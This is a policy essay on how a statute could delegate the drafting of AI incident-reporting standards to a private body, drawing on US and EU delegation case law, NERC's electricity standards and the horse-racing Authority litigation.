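An industry-funded drafter for AI would have stronger reasons than NERC to withhold unfavorable reports, at least if a few developers paid most of its budget. It could cite the reports that suggested a definition worked and omit those that suggested it didn't. Its committees would probably include developers' employees, who should not be reading about their competitors' failures. The enforcing agency would also be a poor choice to hold the reports, because developers might be less candid with an agency that can penalize them. The same concern led aviation to have NASA, rather than the FAA,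 collect its voluntary safety reports.

That leaves a separate public body with no power to punish. In the United States, NIST is the obvious candidate because it doesn't regulate companies and already invites voluntary reports of control incidents. Its AI testing centre has a budget of only about $15 million a year, according to Delo, so it would need more money and staff. Developers could pay through a compulsory levy, as New York's largest developers will for that state's scheme, provided the government collected the money and developers had no say in how NIST spent it. NIST could also face political pressure. An administration embarrassed by the figures could stop publishing them, which is a reason for a statute to require publication.

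Drafters could do much of their work without taking the reports away. The holder's analysts could apply the old and proposed definitions to past reports, then send the drafters the number of events each definition covered and anonymized descriptions of those the proposed one left out. For work that needs the raw logs, such as choosing data fields, a few drafters with no ties to a developer could read full reports on the holder's premises. The approving agency should receive every result the drafters receive and be able to request its own analyses. Otherwise it would have to judge a rule using only the evidence the drafters chose to show it.

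## Legal limits, independence and taking the job back

The approving agency needs that evidence to judge a draft. It also needs the legal power to reject or change one, because American courts let a private body help write binding rules only if a government agency has the final say.

### What American courts allow

A 1935 law let the larger coal producers set wages that also bound their competitors. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it "delegation in its most obnoxious form". The next year, Congress replaced it with a law that let boards of coal producers propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). In *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), a case about horse racing, the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals cited the two cases to show that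 a private body may assist an agency that keeps ultimate authority, but may not make law itself.

The racing litigation is the closest modern test of the kind of body an AI statute might set up. In 2020 Congress gave the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the 2020 Act, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's view. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down this arrangement in November 2022. A month later Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, using wording from the law on the SEC and FINRA. All three appeals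 courts that have considered the amended Act have accepted the Authority's role in writing rules.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court (2025) restated the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided 6–3 (SCOTUSblog, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*). A private company forecasts the income and costs of a federal fund for phone and internet services, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecasts to set a charge on telecoms carriers. The Court upheld this because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can review its actions afresh, and because the company may not make policy. When the challengers complained that the FCC nearly always accepted the forecasts, the Court answered that a forecast has no effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency might therefore satisfy the Constitution even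 if it failed at its job by approving every draft standard with little scrutiny.

The Court then told the appeals courts to reconsider their racing decisions, and the courts disagreed about enforcement. The Authority can investigate people, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue for injunctions without asking the FTC first. An administrative judge and then the FTC can review a fine afterwards. Judge Duncan (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit in June, held in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that this review comes too late. He compares the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the tickets later. In one case he cites, private investigators searched a vet's trailer and found two buckets of a newly banned substance that the vet had forgotten about. The Authority fined the vet $5,000 and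 barred him from practice for 14 months.

The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers six months earlier. It reasoned that the FTC can reverse any fine and could adopt a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before it acts. The Authority had proposed such a rule for subpoenas and lawsuits. Duncan replies that an agency rule cannot change a division of powers that Congress wrote into the statute. Because Oklahoma challenged the enforcement provisions as a whole, the Sixth Circuit needed to find only some lawful uses of them, and it left the power to sue for a later case.

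FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) counts the June ruling as the Fifth Circuit's third in the dispute. According to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, the Eighth Circuit had yet to rule again, the Act was still in effect, and the cases would probably return to the Supreme Court. Anyone drafting a statute should check whether they have. The doctrine could also loosen. Venable's *Enduring Delegations* (2025) notes that Justice Jackson doubts whether the Constitution limits private delegation at all, since its text does not prohibit it.

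### What a reporting statute should reserve

Congress can avoid guessing which appeals court is right by writing a statute that satisfies the stricter one. For incident reporting, this sacrifices little, because there are good reasons to keep enforcement with the government anyway.

| Subject | What the statute should say | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No draft binds anyone until the agency approves it, and the agency may refuse on policy grounds | The FTC's lack of this power sank the original racing Act |
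| Amendment | The agency may add to, change or delete any rule through its own rulemaking | This power saved the Authority's role in 2022 |
| Silence | A draft has no effect if the agency misses its deadline | The Supreme Court relied on the agency's actual approval |
| Enforcement | Only the agency may issue subpoenas, search, fine or sue; the body may refer cases to it | The Fifth Circuit struck down private enforcement |
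| Guidance | The body's advice on its rules binds nobody, and the agency may withdraw it | Otherwise the body could change a rule by reinterpreting it |

These powers belong in the statute. If Congress left the agency to create them later, a court that agreed with Duncan could find that the agency had no authority to do so.

The row on silence differs from the law on FINRA, under which a rule counts as approved if the SEC misses its final deadline. The FCC's regulations also use the words "deemed approved", but the Supreme Court accepted this because the FCC has already reviewed the forecasts and set the charge by that point. An understaffed AI agency might miss a deadline without having read the draft, and a company fined under the resulting rule would have a good argument that a private body had written the law.

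FERC cannot amend NERC's standards, so section 215 lacks one of the powers in the table. It is probably still lawful, because FERC can reject a standard on public-interest grounds and no standard takes effect without its approval. But the arrangement approved in the 1940 decision also let the agency modify what the industry proposed, and a new statute could avoid a dispute over this difference by granting that power. The Sixth Circuit assumed that agency control is enough to make a private body's role lawful, but only because both sides in the case accepted that, so its decision does not settle the point.

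Under a separate doctrine, Congress must also limit the agency by giving it an "intelligible principle" in the statute to follow when it makes rules. A statute that states a purpose and a minimum list of reportable incidents should easily meet that test.

Government control of the body's board can make the body part of the government. Under a 1995 Supreme Court ruling about Amtrak, the passenger railway, this happens when the government creates a corporation by special law to pursue public objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. If that corporation has regulatory power, the Constitution governs how its directors are appointed. The racing Authority avoided this because its founders incorporated it in Delaware before Congress acted, and it chooses its own directors. A legislature can also use a private body that chooses its own directors. If it wants the government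 to appoint most of the board, it should have the President or a department head make the appointments from the start.

Litigation can outlast several generations of AI models. Six years after Congress passed the racing Act, nobody knows whether its enforcement provisions will survive in court, although the Authority had published more than 3,300 enforcement rulings by June 2026. An AI statute should therefore provide that if a court strikes down the private body's role, the rules the agency has already approved stay in force as the agency's own.

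### Limits in the European Union

The European doctrine also began with heavy industry. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies run a fund that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the payments they demanded, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour in 1958. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate discretion so wide that the recipient makes policy.

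American courts mainly consider who has the final say, but under *Meroni* the amount of discretion the outside body has also matters. Final approval may therefore not make a broad delegation lawful in Europe. The Court relaxed the doctrine somewhat in 2014, when it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling in an emergency. EU legislation set precise conditions for using that power, and courts could review each decision. But the authority is a public EU agency, so the ruling is weaker support for delegating to a private body. Under *Meroni*, the Commission could probably let an outside body choose the data fields in an incident report, but letting it decide which harms are serious enough to report would be much riskier.

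Harmonised standards mostly avoid the problem, because companies may ignore them and the Commission decides whether to list them. But the Court of Justice can interpret them, because it held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In that case, the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre had cracked because the stone beneath it contained pyrite, and an Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for such stone. If a developer and an authority disagreed about the wording of a harmonised standard on AI, the Court could settle the disagreement, and the interpretation of the committee that wrote the standard would not be decisive.

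A 2022 case shows what can go wrong when a law makes a private standard compulsory. EU law requires cigarette makers to measure tar and nicotine by methods that ISO publishes, a technical choice that determines how harmful a cigarette appears. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that these methods understate what smokers inhale, because a smoker's fingers cover ventilation holes in the filter that stay open in the test machine. The Court held that the standards bound companies with access to the text through their national standards bodies, but not the general public, because the Official Journal had not published them.

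The Court extended public access to harmonised standards in March 2024. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four such standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled that the public interest in reading texts that form part of EU law overrode those interests. The same reasoning would apply to a harmonised standard on incident reporting.

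### Money, seats, votes and departures

A body can satisfy all these courts and still serve the companies it regulates. Its independence from them depends on how it raises money, who governs it, who votes on its drafts and where its staff go next. Three American bodies have settled the first two matters differently:

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses the board | Industry's place on it |
|---|---|---|---|
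| NERC | Electricity users, through charges on utilities | Representatives of its members | None, apart from NERC's own president |
| Racing Authority | The racing industry, through fees | A nominating committee of seven outsiders chose the first directors and recommends replacements | Four of nine seats |
| FCC's fund administrator | Telecoms carriers, through the fund | The FCC | Carriers share the board with schools, libraries and other groups |

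All three get their money from the industry or its customers, so industry money alone need not compromise a drafter. It is more dangerous if companies can withhold the money, so the statute should make the charge compulsory and set it by formula. The agency should approve the budget several years at a time. The agency could also use the budget as leverage, so it should have to publish its reasons for any cut.

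Conflict-of-interest rules can also help a statute survive a legal challenge. Horse owners and trainers argued that the racing Act denied them due process by letting competitors regulate them, which was also part of the objection in *Carter Coal*. Duncan rejected the claim because the Act bars people with a financial interest in the horses it covers, along with their employees and close relatives, from the board. The challengers complained that the ban ignored stakes in racetracks. An AI statute could easily leave a similar gap. Its ban should cover unvested shares, which many former employees of AI companies hold, and indirect stakes. For example, someone who owns shares in Google's parent company also has an interest in Anthropic, because Google has invested in it.

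A ban that strict would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models fail. It should apply fully to the board and to whoever drafts the reporting trigger, the severity threshold and the reporting deadline. Engineers on loan from developers could still help write the data fields, where they know the most and have less to gain.

The voting rules need to differ from NERC's, whose ballots draw on hundreds of companies. There are only about six frontier developers, so three or four could outvote smaller rivals. It would be safer to give companies a right to comment but no vote on what triggers a report. Outvoted members also need some protection. When the steelworkers' union lost patience with the oil industry's committee, its only effective protest was to leave. A statute could let any member attach a dissent to a draft and require the agency to answer it before approving the text.

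Staff who leave can take secrets with them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audits of American listed companies. In 2015 one of its inspectors joined KPMG, a firm it inspects, and brought confidential information about which audits the Board planned to examine. Others later supplied more, and KPMG reviewed some of those audits in advance. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle with the SEC, partly over this. A drafter who had read competitors' incident reports would be at least as valuable to an AI developer as the inspector was to KPMG.

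Federal limits on former officials' work cover government employees, so the statute would need its own limits for the body's staff. It could bar people who have read confidential reports from working for a developer for a year or two, and require them to stop work on a draft as soon as they discuss a job with a company the draft affects. Long bans discourage good applicants, especially when developers pay much more. The body could reduce that problem by paying people during the waiting period and letting few of them see raw reports.

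A delegated body would still not be independent of the government, because the case law requires it to be subordinate to the agency. Congress can protect the minimum list from a hostile administration by putting it in the statute, but it cannot lawfully let a private body overrule the agency.

### Cold weather: ten years from warning to rule

In early February 2011 a storm froze equipment at power stations across Texas and the Southwest, and about 4.4 million customers lost power over several days. Staff from FERC and NERC jointly investigated and found that many plants had not prepared for winter, although Texas officials had recommended precautions after a similar freeze in 1989. The investigators called for better preparation, and NERC responded with a voluntary guideline.

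Another cold spell nearly caused blackouts across the south-central states in January 2018. In 2019 a second joint inquiry recommended a mandatory standard, and NERC started drafting one. It had not finished when a much worse storm reached Texas in February 2021. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

NERC's trustees adopted the first cold-weather standards that June, and FERC approved them in August. Plants had to comply from April 2023, twelve years after the first storm. In 2023 FERC approved a stricter standard, but objected that it let plant owners judge whether technical or commercial constraints excused them from a requirement. FERC ordered objective criteria, asked for further changes in 2024, and approved a third version in September 2025. Letting owners judge their own exemptions resembles the fault in NERC's cyber-incident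 standard.

NERC's voting system may explain part of the delay, since the standards imposed costs on companies that had a say in drafting them. FERC shares the blame because it had been able to order a standard since 2005 and did not do so after 2011. Government drafters in Texas did little better at first. The state had two warnings of its own before 2021 but never made plants prepare properly. After the blackouts, it moved faster than NERC, passing a law in June 2021 and adopting a binding rule that October.

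A power to demand a rule is of little use if the agency can ignore the need for one. An AI statute should therefore require the agency to decide whether to revise the standard after a serious incident that it did not cover. The agency could have 90 days to order a revision or publish its reasons for refusing. In 2011, such a duty would have required FERC to defend a voluntary guideline in public, and courts or Congress could have reviewed its reasons.

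### Signs of failure and what to do about them

The agency should know in advance what would count as failure, because each delay or weak draft will come with a plausible excuse. Most of the signs below have already appeared in electricity or oil:

| Sign | What to check first | Response | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body misses a deadline | Whether the deadline was realistic | Put a default rule into force | A default that has already been through public comment |
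| The agency remands the same provision twice | Whether its objections were clear | Write the provision itself | Power to amend, and staff who can draft |
| Companies file few reports despite known incidents | Whether the definition excluded the incidents or companies ignored it | Order a revision of the definition, or penalise the companies | Its own list of incidents, and access to logs |
| Companies often excuse themselves from a duty | How many do so, and why | Narrow the exception | A rule that makes them report each use |
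| Members from outside the industry resign | What they say about the voting | Change the voting rules or remove directors | Power over the body's constitution and board |
| Problems continue after correction | Whether anyone else could do the work | Withdraw certification, wholly or in part | Staff, money, and rights to the text and records |

A low number of reports is the hardest sign to interpret, since it may mean that little went wrong. To check, the agency can compare the reports with incidents that outsiders find. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year, while victims, journalists and researchers find 20 that meet the same definition. If developers had already reported 8 of those 20, their reporting rate is 40%. At that rate, the 30 reports imply a total of 30/0.4 = 75 incidents.

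That estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 cases. The reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, which puts the total between 50 and 150. Outsiders also tend to find the more visible incidents, which companies are probably more willing to report, so the true total may be higher still. Even so, a rate that stayed low for two years would justify an audit of company logs. Incidents outside the definition need a separate count, because they are evidence of a fault in the standard and give no reason to fine anyone.

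A directed revision is the mildest response. The agency names the subject, sets a date and says what the new text must achieve. FERC did all this in its 2018 order on cyber incidents, and the resulting standard still had a gap. To avoid that, an AI agency could attach past incidents to its order and require the new definition to cover them. It would need staff who understand those incidents, though fewer than it would need to write the definition itself.

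A default rule puts more pressure on the drafters, because they can no longer keep a weak rule in place by being slow. The Commission's common specifications play a similar role in the EU. An American agency has to prepare its default early, since it must normally take public comment first, and CISA's experience with cyber reporting suggests that this could take years. The default can be crude, such as a rule that requires a report within 72 hours of the first sign that an agent had acted on an outside system without its operator intending it. Companies that disliked this rule would have a reason to help finish a better one.

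When the agency writes a provision itself, it must explain its choice well enough to survive in court. The Sixth Circuit, citing an earlier Supreme Court decision, says it is enough to have good reasons and to believe the new policy is better, so the agency does not have to prove that its policy is better than the delegated body's. But an agency that has relied on outside drafters for years may have nobody left who can write a provision, so it should keep a small technical team and have that team draft at least one a year.

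A threat to withdraw certification is credible only if the government can manage without the body. FERC's regulations allow it to suspend or withdraw NERC's certification, but it has never done so, and no other organisation is ready to take over. The racing Act names the Authority itself, so the FTC cannot appoint a replacement. An AI statute should describe the qualifications and let the agency choose who meets them. It should also give the government a free licence to the body's texts and a copy of its working records, and keep approved rules in force after the body has gone.

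The agency could also take back part of the job. If the drafters handled data fields well but kept defining "loss of control" in a way that let companies decide for themselves what counted, the agency could take over that definition alone. This would require far fewer staff than writing the whole standard, and companies would not have to change their reporting forms.

An administration could misuse these powers, for instance by dismissing a body whose definitions had produced embarrassing reports. The statute should require the agency to publish its findings before it withdraws certification, give the body a chance to reply, and allow a court to review the decision. Those steps might add several months to a dismissal, but a bad rule need not stay in place during that time, because orders to revise a rule and default rules that have already been through public comment can take effect without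 the same steps.
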